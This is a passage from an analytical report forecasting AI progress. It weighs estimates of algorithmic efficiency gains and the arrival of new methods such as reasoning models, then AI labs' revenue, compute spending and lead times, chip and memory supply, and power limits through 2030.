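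80,000 Hours replies that more pretraining and longer context windows might be enough. A model that could read everything a company had written in a year might not need to change its parameters. Astra's results partly support this. Astra learned the rules of new games from its own record of play, and in a run with OpenAI's features it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It did much worse when it lost access to its earlier reasoning, so memory outside the parameters can matter a lot. But ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most jobs.

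Companies can also train the next model on agents' successful work. Every copy of that model would then benefit from what any agent had learned, but only after a delay and only where someone can tell which work succeeded. 80,000 Hours adds that researchers are already working on continual learning, though this is not evidence that any particular method works.

If Dwarkesh Patel is right, agents could reach a time horizon of a month and still be unable to replace an employee for that long. METR's human times are closer to a new hire's, so they leave out much of the advantage people gain on the job. A better test of his claim would be to give an agent dozens of tasks from one project in sequence and measure whether it improves as much as a new employee does.

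## Algorithmic efficiency and the arrival of new methods

The effective compute calculation assumes that better algorithms make each unit of training compute go about 3x further every year. Researchers can count chips, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency from the models companies release, and their estimates range from almost no improvement to 60x a year.

### How researchers measure the saving

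The usual method is to fix a level of capability and compare how much compute developers needed to reach it in different years. For example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Over seven years, that is

700^(1/7) = 2.5x a year.

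GPT-2 is a very weak model by today's standards, so this says little about the savings at higher levels of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, covered stronger models by placing 179 of them on a single scale, using the method behind the ECI. They assumed that a model's capability *C* rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute *F*:

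*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the capability gained from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, the team used families of models that Meta had trained in several sizes with the same recipe, so that compute was the main difference within each family. Three generations of Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the models that set new records, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of

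e^(0.297/0.168) = 5.9

each year, or about 6x.

In this method, *b* absorbs any improvement that training compute doesn't explain, so the result is very sensitive to *k*. The gain is 4x a year with *k* = 0.20, from Llama 2 alone, and 20x a year with *k* = 0.12, from Llama 3.1. The full range is 1x to 50x, and each of the three values of *k* comes from only four models. The team is suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

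### Why the estimates differ

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the familiar figure of 3x a year. It studied about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved roughly every eight months. The data cover only pretraining and end before reasoning models appeared.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. For each of several capability levels, the author fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The average slope, using subjective weights, was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60x, while the median was 16x. The author forecast 20x for the following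 year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

| Estimate | What it follows | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | 2.5x |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models that set capability records | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models with the highest *b* at each date | 9x (3x to 40x) |
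| MIRI | Least compute yet for a given capability | 16x to 60x |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI's figure is for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing larger model falls. Developers who are catching up know that the target is reachable and can train on a stronger model's answers. They may also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which would exaggerate the progress. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, agrees that 3x is too low for catch-up progress.

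A forecast of the best models needs to know how much better algorithms add at the largest training budgets, and MIRI's rate is far too high for that. If training compute grew 4x a year and efficiency 60x, effective compute would grow 240x a year. It would have reached 300,000 times GPT-4's level in 2.3 years, by the summer of 2025. GPT-5 came out that August. It scores 2.65 on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, against 1.60 for GPT-4. With *k* = 0.168, that gain is equivalent to

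e^(1.05/0.168) = 520

times as much compute with GPT-4's algorithms, or about 13x a year.

This is close to the 12x a year that 80,000 Hours uses, but the split between compute and efficiency looks different. If GPT-5 used three times GPT-4's training compute, efficiency grew between 8x and 9x a year, though that figure includes gains from RL and longer reasoning. Most leading models of the period used less compute than that. The calculation depends on one pair of models and an uncertain *k*. The Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 values of *k* give growth in effective compute of 9x and 38x a year.

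### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models, replaced individual components with older versions and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components made less than a twofold difference. Together they made training 7.9x more efficient than with an LSTM, the standard type of network before the transformer, which today's leading language models use. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7x, so improvements don't simply multiply, even at a single model size.

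Most of the missing gain appeared when the team compared networks of different sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach one level of loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Suppose that an LSTM's reducible loss falls in proportion to *F*^(−*p*) and a transformer's to *F*^(−*q*), where *q* is larger. The compute saved by using a transformer is then proportional to

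*F*^(1 − *p/q*),

so it grows as training runs get larger, even if nobody invents anything new.

The team extended these trends to 1.3e22 FLOP, its figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching to transformers gives a 352x gain, adopting Chinchilla's balance between parameters and data gives another 3.7x, and all the improvements that don't depend on scale give 2.6x. Together these multiply to roughly 3,400x, and the two that depend on scale account for 88% of the logarithm of that total. At 1e16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20x.

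The rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older algorithm researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger sparse transformers, whose efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year but whose advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2x. A forecaster who starts from GPT-4, which is already a transformer, therefore shouldn't project gains that came from abandoning LSTMs.

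Scale-dependence also undermines the practice of multiplying growth in compute by a fixed growth in efficiency. That practice assumes that efficiency would still grow 3x a year if training runs stopped getting larger. Suppose instead that 88% of the 3x, on a logarithmic scale, came from compute growing 4x a year. If compute grows by a factor *g* a year, efficiency then grows by about 1.14 × *g*^0.70, and effective compute grows as follows:

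| Growth in training compute | Effective compute, efficiency independent of scale | Effective compute, 88% dependent on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 12x | 12x |
| 3x | 9x | 7.4x |
| 2x | 6x | 3.7x |
| None | 3x | 1.1x |

When training compute grows at its historical rate of 4x a year, the two assumptions give the same result, so it is hard to tell them apart from past data. But if training compute grows only 2x a year for five years, effective compute rises about 7,800-fold under one and 690-fold under the other.

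The 88% figure is probably too high for current models. It comes largely from a change of architecture that companies made years ago, and from experiments with at most 29 million parameters. It also depends on how well the team tuned its LSTMs, which few researchers have studied at scale. The study's estimate of the total gain has already fallen by about half from the 6,930x in an earlier version (cited in Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Comparisons among recent transformers, including the 6x estimate, still show rapid progress, but there is too little data to test whether efficiency depends on scale, so they assume it doesn't. Forecasters who expect compute growth to slow should therefore calculate the result both with and without that dependence.

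Slower compute growth could also delay the discovery of better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention whose benefits increase with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers may drop it before trying it on a large model.

### Better data and the risk of counting twice

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better training data. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by separating improvements in models from improvements in data. They compared GPT-2's design with that of OLMo-2, a much later open model with a better optimiser and other new components. They also compared OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, with 2025 collections drawn from the whole web. Developers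 of these newer datasets train a program to select the text most likely to improve a model.

Data accounted for most of the progress, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models was much less important. Their finding is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest gain came from the transformer, because GPT-2 and OLMo-2 are both transformers and the experiment therefore leaves out that gain.

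Better data can cause forecasters to count the same progress twice. If a company pretrains its next model on correct solutions from RL, that model reaches a given score with less pretraining compute, so pretraining appears to have become more efficient. A forecaster who has already included the effect of more RL would count this gain again.

Distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, creates a similar problem. Suppose a model from last year took 2e25 FLOP to train. This year a company trains a much better model with 1e26 FLOP, then spends 1e24 FLOP training a small model to imitate it well enough to match last year's. Comparing only the two equally capable models gives a 20-fold gain in efficiency. But the small model depended on a training run five times larger than last year's, and a forecast based on drivers already counts that run as growth in pretraining. Ho, Denain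 and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason.

RL has an even larger effect on the estimates. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that moving from conventional to reasoning models was worth about as much as 10x more pretraining compute. This is a compute-equivalent gain, the same measure that Davidson and colleagues used for scaffolds. The gain applies to benchmarks that reward reasoning, and each answer costs much more. Formulas like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* include only training compute, so any improvement from longer reasoning also appears as better algorithms.

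At 6x a year, efficiency improves 36x in two years. If reasoning models supplied 10x of that, everything else supplied 3.6x, or 1.9x a year. A forecaster can use the 6x rate without a separate allowance for RL and test-time compute, or use about 1.9x and add the gains from those methods separately. Adding those gains to the 6x rate would count the reasoning models' 10x gain twice.

### What sped progress up in 2024

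Reasoning models are also the most common explanation for the ECI rising about 90% faster after April 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues found nearly the same change on their own scale, from 0.35 units a year before then to 0.69 after. This acceleration could partly be chance. When the team ran the same test on simulated data with no acceleration, the test wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. The increase in the actual data, 1.95-fold, was also just short of the twofold change the test was designed to detect. But METR found that time horizons, which it measures on different tasks, also began to grow faster in 2024.

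It is possible to check whether a tenfold compute-equivalent gain is large enough to explain the change. With *k* = 0.168, it adds

0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 units.

Between April 2024 and GPT-5's release 16 months later, the faster trend added about 0.45 units more than the old trend would have. The introduction of reasoning models could therefore explain most of the acceleration over that period (from 60% to all of it, depending on the Llama estimate of *k*). The timing fits less well, because the trend appears to change several months before o1 came out. But the change is hard to date precisely from so few data points, and every model that set a record on this scale after the autumn of 2024 was a reasoning model.

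A one-off gain would raise capability once and then leave it growing at its old rate. Yet the time horizon was still doubling about every four months in 2026, so companies must have kept finding gains. The rapid increase in RL compute is an obvious candidate. If so, the faster trend depended partly on RL's rising share of training compute, which has little room left to grow. Larger pretraining runs may since have supplied some of the gains, as the results for Claude Mythos suggest.

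### Whether new drivers will keep arriving

Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, argues that a new driver has appeared every one or two years, and that at least one more should arrive by 2030. He thinks this is more than luck, because researchers look for a new method when they notice that the current one is giving smaller returns. He estimates that deeper advances, such as the transformer or deep learning itself, arrive about once every ten years.

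The record is short, and the rate depends on how one counts. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and late 2026, three drivers joined pretraining: RL for reasoning, longer test-time reasoning and useful agents. But RL and longer reasoning arrived together in o1. Counting them as one leaves two arrivals in more than seven years, or about one every three and a half. Suppose, for illustration, that new drivers arrive at random at a steady average rate:

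| Average gap between arrivals | Chance of at least one in two years | Chance of at least one in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 74% | 93% |
| 3.5 years | 44% | 68% |
| 10 years | 18% | 33% |

Under either way of counting the recent drivers, another is more likely than not to arrive by 2030. But there is much less reason to be confident that one will arrive before compute growth slows, perhaps in 2028.

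People also call a method a driver only after it succeeds, so the count leaves out methods that seemed promising but contributed little. Hindsight is only part of the explanation, though. In 2023, before the first reasoning models, Villalobos and Atkinson described how test-time compute could substitute for training, and Davidson and colleagues measured gains from scaffolds. A fairer test of Todd's claim would be to list today's candidates, such as continual learning, and see how many have become important by 2030.

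The more serious problem is that new drivers may depend on the growth they are meant to replace. RL on reasoning succeeded partly because larger pretraining runs had already produced models that could earn some reward, which *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) counts as a breakthrough in data. Researchers also needed enough compute to try RL. Slower growth in compute and research staff could therefore make new drivers rarer, and Todd's prediction assumes that both keep rising.

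A new driver would also have to be large enough to offset slower growth in compute. If growth in training compute fell from 4x to 2x a year while efficiency still grew 3x, effective compute would fall behind its earlier trend by a factor of two each year. A tenfold gain like the one from reasoning models would make up for 3.3 years of that shortfall. If 88% of efficiency gains depend on scale, efficiency would grow more slowly too, so the annual shortfall would be 3.2-fold and the same gain would cover only two years. Companies would then need another driver as large as reasoning models every two years, just as slower growth in compute made new ones harder to find.

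## Money and lead times for compute

How soon compute growth slows depends on how much people will pay for compute and how long the hardware takes to build. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Customers pay to use the laboratories' models, investors cover the losses, and much of this money goes to the cloud companies, which add their own profits and loans to build data centres and fill them with chips.

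### Revenue and who covers the losses

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a person familiar with the figures whom The Information quotes in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Both figures are unaudited. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter in a stock-market filing, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Quarterly figures in such filings are usually unaudited too, though companies are legally liable for them.

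Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues aren't directly comparable because, when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole sale and OpenAI counts only its own cut (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no cut when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion in August 2026, according to You and Bye. Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). A steady 47% a quarter would still be 4.7x a year. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion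 at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). These figures are also unaudited.

Until recently, customers paid for only part of training. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Its revenue that year was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), which left less than $2 billion for training. OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 showed revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier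 of compute.

Investors are still willing to cover the gap between AI companies' spending and revenue. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (CNA, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026). Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It raised another $26 billion privately from companies including Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Broadcom (Israel National News, *From record IPO to market surge*, 2026).

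Several of those investors also sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, so some of the money they invest returns to them as revenue. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) describes a deal in which Amazon invested $5 billion, with an option for up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed over $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. The full $25 billion would cover at most a quarter of that commitment. Such deals let laboratories expand faster than their revenue alone would allow, but they make suppliers' sales a poor guide to demand from final customers.

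Most of the hardware spending comes from the large cloud companies. Their capital spending was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion for 2027. Some of this pays for leases and power contracts that will provide capacity only later, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes. In June, Epoch projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter (Epoch AI, *The finances of AI*). Here too, spending is growing by taking a rising share of the money available. Once it takes all of the operating cash flow, it can keep growing faster than that cash flow only if the companies borrow more, sell shares or run down their savings.

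### How fast the laboratories are growing

In November 2026, Epoch AI found that compute spending is growing about 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion annualised, against $433 million in all of 2023. In the company's filing, these expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were 4.3 times those of a year earlier, which supports the estimated growth rate. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 figure.

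If chips become 30% more cost-effective a year, tripling spending over a year buys 3.9 times as much computing power. OpenAI's disclosures fit this. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year, after allowing for more efficient chips.

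A shortage has the opposite effect because it raises prices. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Anthropic bought $5 billion of capacity in the third quarter on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Higher prices therefore account for part of the 4x growth in Anthropic's spending.

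### Outgrowing the world's supply

The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI's computing power could grow faster than that because the company started with a small share of the total.

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. They had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, out of roughly 12 to 16 million in use worldwide. (Chip companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million, but data centres take time to install them.) Google and Meta owned about a third of the total, and You's rough guess is that half of this went to their leading AI models. Companies used other chips to recommend posts and advertisements, run smaller companies' models or work on problems outside language.

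The laboratories' revenue is growing so quickly that they can outbid many of these users. But some deals only move compute from one laboratory to another. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, which raises Anthropic's share of compute but not the three laboratories' combined share.

The limit comes sooner for new chips than for the total stock. Suppose the three laboratories hold a share *s* of the world's compute, their compute grows by a factor *g* a year and the world's by a factor *w*. They then need a share

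*s*(*g* − 1) / (*w* − 1)

of all the compute that comes into use over the next year. The table starts from 25% at the end of 2025 and assumes that growth rates stay constant, no chips retire and the laboratories don't take over chips that others already use.

| Growth per year (laboratories / world) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x / 2.5x | 50% | 80% | 128% | | |
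| 4x / 3x | 38% | 50% | 67% | 89% | 119% |
| 3x / 2.5x | 33% | 40% | 48% | 58% | 69% |

In the first row, the laboratories would need more than all the world's new compute in 2028. In the second, which uses You's illustrative growth rates, they would reach that point in 2030. The practical limit is lower because Google, Meta and many others will also buy chips. If the three laboratories can't get more than about two thirds of new compute, their growth has to slow in 2027, 2029 or 2030, depending on the row. Starting from 20% instead of 25% delays these limits by half a year to a little over a year.

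OpenAI's plans point to the middle of this range. The company forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. You's example of 12 GW would mean growth of 2.5x a year in electrical capacity and perhaps 3.3x in computing power. If computing power grew 3.3x a year at all three laboratories and 2.5x worldwide, the laboratories would need almost the same shares as in the second row. They would then run out of room to keep growing faster than the world total around 2028 or 2029.

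After that, a laboratory's compute could grow only about as fast as the world's. By You's calculation, keeping up 4x growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $4 trillion in 2029, or nearly 4% of the world's current output. He doesn't expect progress to stop if spending falls short, because even a constant budget would keep adding chips for years, and each new generation would be better.

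### The lead-time argument

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a September 2025 piece for Epoch AI that lead times would slow the growth of compute even if investors could afford much more of it. Lead time is the delay between deciding to add compute and having it in use. A laboratory can rent a few thousand chips within days, but a much larger order may require a new data centre, a power plant or even a new fab (a factory that makes chips).

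| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

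Lead times matter because nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, then wait until the new models are on sale before deciding whether to fund another. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. If investors wait for results at each stage, longer construction times also delay their next decision. Between the first and last rows of the table, investment rises 10,000-fold and lead time grows by four to five years, so each tenfold rise adds about a year on average.

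Their example is OpenAI, which they thought had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2x a year. Without longer lead times, it would reach $1 trillion in

log(1,000 / 15) / log 2.2 = 5.3 years,

or around the end of 2030. The increase amounts to 1.8 tenfold steps, so an extra year for each step would move the date to 2032 or 2033. Edelman and Ho give 2035.

They explain only that the delays "accumulate". If that means the first step adds one year and the second adds two, the total delay is 2.6 years and the date is still 2033. Their table could justify a longer delay, because lead times rise from about two years at $30 billion to four or five at $300 billion. Extending that steeper rise to $1 trillion gives roughly 2035. But they say they added one year per tenfold increase, and later in the article they use eight months, which would give early 2032. Their stated assumptions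 therefore support 2032 or 2033, and they don't explain what else would give 2035.

The starting point is also doubtful. Edelman and Ho took the 2.2x from OpenAI's yearly spending on compute, which rose from about $6 billion to $13 billion, but their argument depends on the cost of building the hardware. Epoch later estimated that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front. At that price, OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 would have cost about $72 billion to build, and $1 trillion would pay for 26 GW. If OpenAI reached 12 GW in 2027, it would be nearly halfway to that total.

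### What has happened since

OpenAI's compute spending has grown about 3x a year, faster than the 2.2x in the original forecast. At 3x, spending would rise from $15 billion to $1 trillion in 3.8 years. Adding a year for each tenfold increase makes it 5.6 years, so spending would reach $1 trillion in early 2031. This weakens the forecast more than the argument behind it, because many of the data centres that opened in 2026 began as projects a year or two earlier, and no laboratory has yet reached the scale at which Edelman and Ho expected labs to need new fabs.

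One reason for the faster growth is that revenue arrived early, at least at Anthropic. In late 2025 the company was aiming for annualised revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion in 2026 and revenue of $70 billion in 2028, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* (2025). By the third quarter of 2026 its annualised revenue was already $68 billion. Investors could see that existing models were selling well before the next data centre opened.

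OpenAI's record is less encouraging. It was then aiming for about $100 billion of revenue by 2027 and now expects $105 billion that year. But it had expected to burn $14 billion in cash in 2026 and will probably burn three times as much.

Laboratories have also committed to later steps before seeing the returns on earlier ones. Anthropic has about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases extending to 2045, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup this spending.

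Competition helps explain why laboratories take the risk, because one that waits for proof of demand may find that its competitors have already reserved the chips. In December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised unnamed rivals for taking too much risk, and he later stressed that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of them. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Kim argues that Anthropic underestimated demand and would suffer for its caution. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts in the third quarter are consistent with that argument.

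Lenders have so far been willing to finance the growth in compute. Epoch AI concluded in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (August 2026) that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on that growth. Banks, insurers and private funds will lend against a laboratory's promise of long-term payments if an established supplier, such as Google or Broadcom, takes on part of the risk.

The step-by-step decisions that Edelman and Ho described remain despite these commitments. Only about $70 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments falls due within twelve months. Broadcom has told regulators that Anthropic's use of additional compute depends on its commercial performance, according to *Anthropic announces deal with Google Broadcom says revenue has tripled*. Suppliers and investors can start work on the next step early and still cut back if sales are lower than expected.

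Faster construction could shorten the delays. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to put newly delivered hardware into paid use in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. Developers can also apply for permits before they have raised all the money. Edelman and Ho accept that each tenfold rise might add only four months, which on their original figures would put $1 trillion in 2031. But faster work on data centres doesn't shorten the years it takes to build a fab, so it helps least with the largest increases.

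### Paying for another hundredfold rise

Todd cites a projection by Amodei that a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute would cost about $10 billion to train. The leading companies could already afford this, since their combined revenue exceeds $100 billion a year. A hundredfold rise in all the compute a laboratory uses would cost far more.

Suppose a laboratory starts by spending $50 billion a year on compute, as OpenAI planned to do in 2026, and chips become 1.3x more cost-effective each year. If the rise takes *T* years, the annual bill grows by a factor of

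100 / 1.3^*T*.

Suppose also that compute costs 60% of revenue, about what Anthropic spent in the third quarter, when it nearly broke even. The last column shows how fast revenue would have to grow from $50 billion, OpenAI's current annualised figure.

| Growth in compute per year | Time to 100x | Annual compute bill | Revenue needed | Revenue growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.3 years | $2.1 trillion | $3.5 trillion | 3.6x |
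| 3x | 4.2 years | $1.7 trillion | $2.8 trillion | 2.6x |
| 2x | 6.6 years | $0.9 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 1.7x |

A slower rise in compute is cheaper because chips have longer to improve. If compute grew 4x a year, a single laboratory would need revenue equal to about 3% of the world's current output by early 2030. Its revenue would have to grow 3.6x a year, which is comparable to recent growth. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. But 3.6x is faster than the tripling OpenAI expects in 2027, and the growth would have to continue from a much higher base. In a naive extrapolation by You and Bye, AI revenue that kept tripling every year would match the size of today's world economy in about six years.

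Investors could pay for some of the rise before the revenue arrives, as they do now. But if the laboratory in the first row reached only $1 trillion in revenue, it would need at least $1.1 trillion a year from investors to cover its compute bill, or more than 13 share offerings the size of Anthropic's.

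## Chips and electricity

A laboratory can use only the compute that suppliers have built and connected to power, however much it is willing to pay. Much of the 2.5x annual growth in the computing power of new AI chips has come from factories switching from making phone and PC chips to making AI chips, which can't continue for long.

### From silicon to data centre

An AI chip starts on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. TSMC uses light to print circuits on it in dozens of layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC cuts the finished wafer into logic dies, which do the calculations. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the dies with data. TSMC then joins the dies and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. The finished chips go into servers,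 which need a data centre with enough electricity and cooling.

A shortage at any stage limits the whole supply chain, and the stage that limits output most keeps changing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025. According to the industry figures Epoch AI uses, TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later.

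Memory then became the main limit, and Epoch AI expects this to last through 2027. Newer chips need far more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, double what the H200 has. High-bandwidth memory also takes up a lot of factory space, because it needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in 2024 to 63% in 2025, according to Epoch. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines.

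That last figure comes from *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, which Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) wrote for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They think the biggest constraint may instead be logic wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which all the main AI chips are moving to in 2026. TSMC lacks the cleanroom space to add enough machines, and they expect it to fall short of demand for two years.

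A chip needs both logic and memory, so it matters little to a forecaster which shortage is worse. Chiam and colleagues calculate that giving AI a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, but only if there were enough memory and packaging for them. A 10% fall in phone and PC shipments would free memory equal to only about 3% of total demand.

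### What Epoch thought possible by 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030 if the money were available. It considered four limits separately:

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency (the minimum time to process data in sequence) | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Taking all four together, Epoch judged runs of 2e29 FLOP feasible, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. It expected electricity to become the limit first, followed by chips. To reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030, compute for the largest run would have to grow about 3x a year from Grok 4's 5e26 in July 2025, which is slower than the historical rate.

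Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, revisited the question in September 2025. It projected that the largest runs of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much compute as the leading models of 2025, and found no compelling reason for the trend to stop before then. But it reported that the compute in the largest runs was growing 4x to 5x a year, while the world's installed AI computing power was growing only 2.3x a year.

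Individual training runs can grow faster than the world's total supply of AI chips because each uses only about 2.5% of that supply while it lasts. The 2024 study assumed that a single run could use about 26%. At these growth rates, the largest run would reach that share between late 2028 and late 2029, and could then grow only as fast as the total supply.

### Why chip growth has to slow

Total AI computing power is also growing partly because AI chips use a rising share of wafers. If chips improve 1.3x a year, increasing computing power 2.5x a year requires about 1.9x as many chips each year. TSMC's wafer capacity grew only 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to Epoch's 2024 study, which is too slow to supply those chips without diverting wafers from other products.

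Estimates of AI's share of advanced chip production vary widely. 80,000 Hours puts it at around half of the most advanced capacity. Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. But Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025. Epoch's total includes the older 5-nanometre generation, and Epoch counts only the AI chips themselves, while SemiAnalysis also counts the processors and networking chips around them.

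The choice of measure moves the date of the slowdown by several years. If total wafer output grows 20% a year, AI's share has to rise by

2.5 / (1.3 × 1.2) = 1.6x a year

to sustain current growth. Starting from 60% in 2026, it would reach 100% in about a year. From 12% in 2025, it would take four and a half years. The first figure is more relevant to the next two years, because the new chips need the 3-nanometre process. The second suggests that there is still capacity to win over later, as TSMC converts older factories or AI chips move to newer processes that phones use now.

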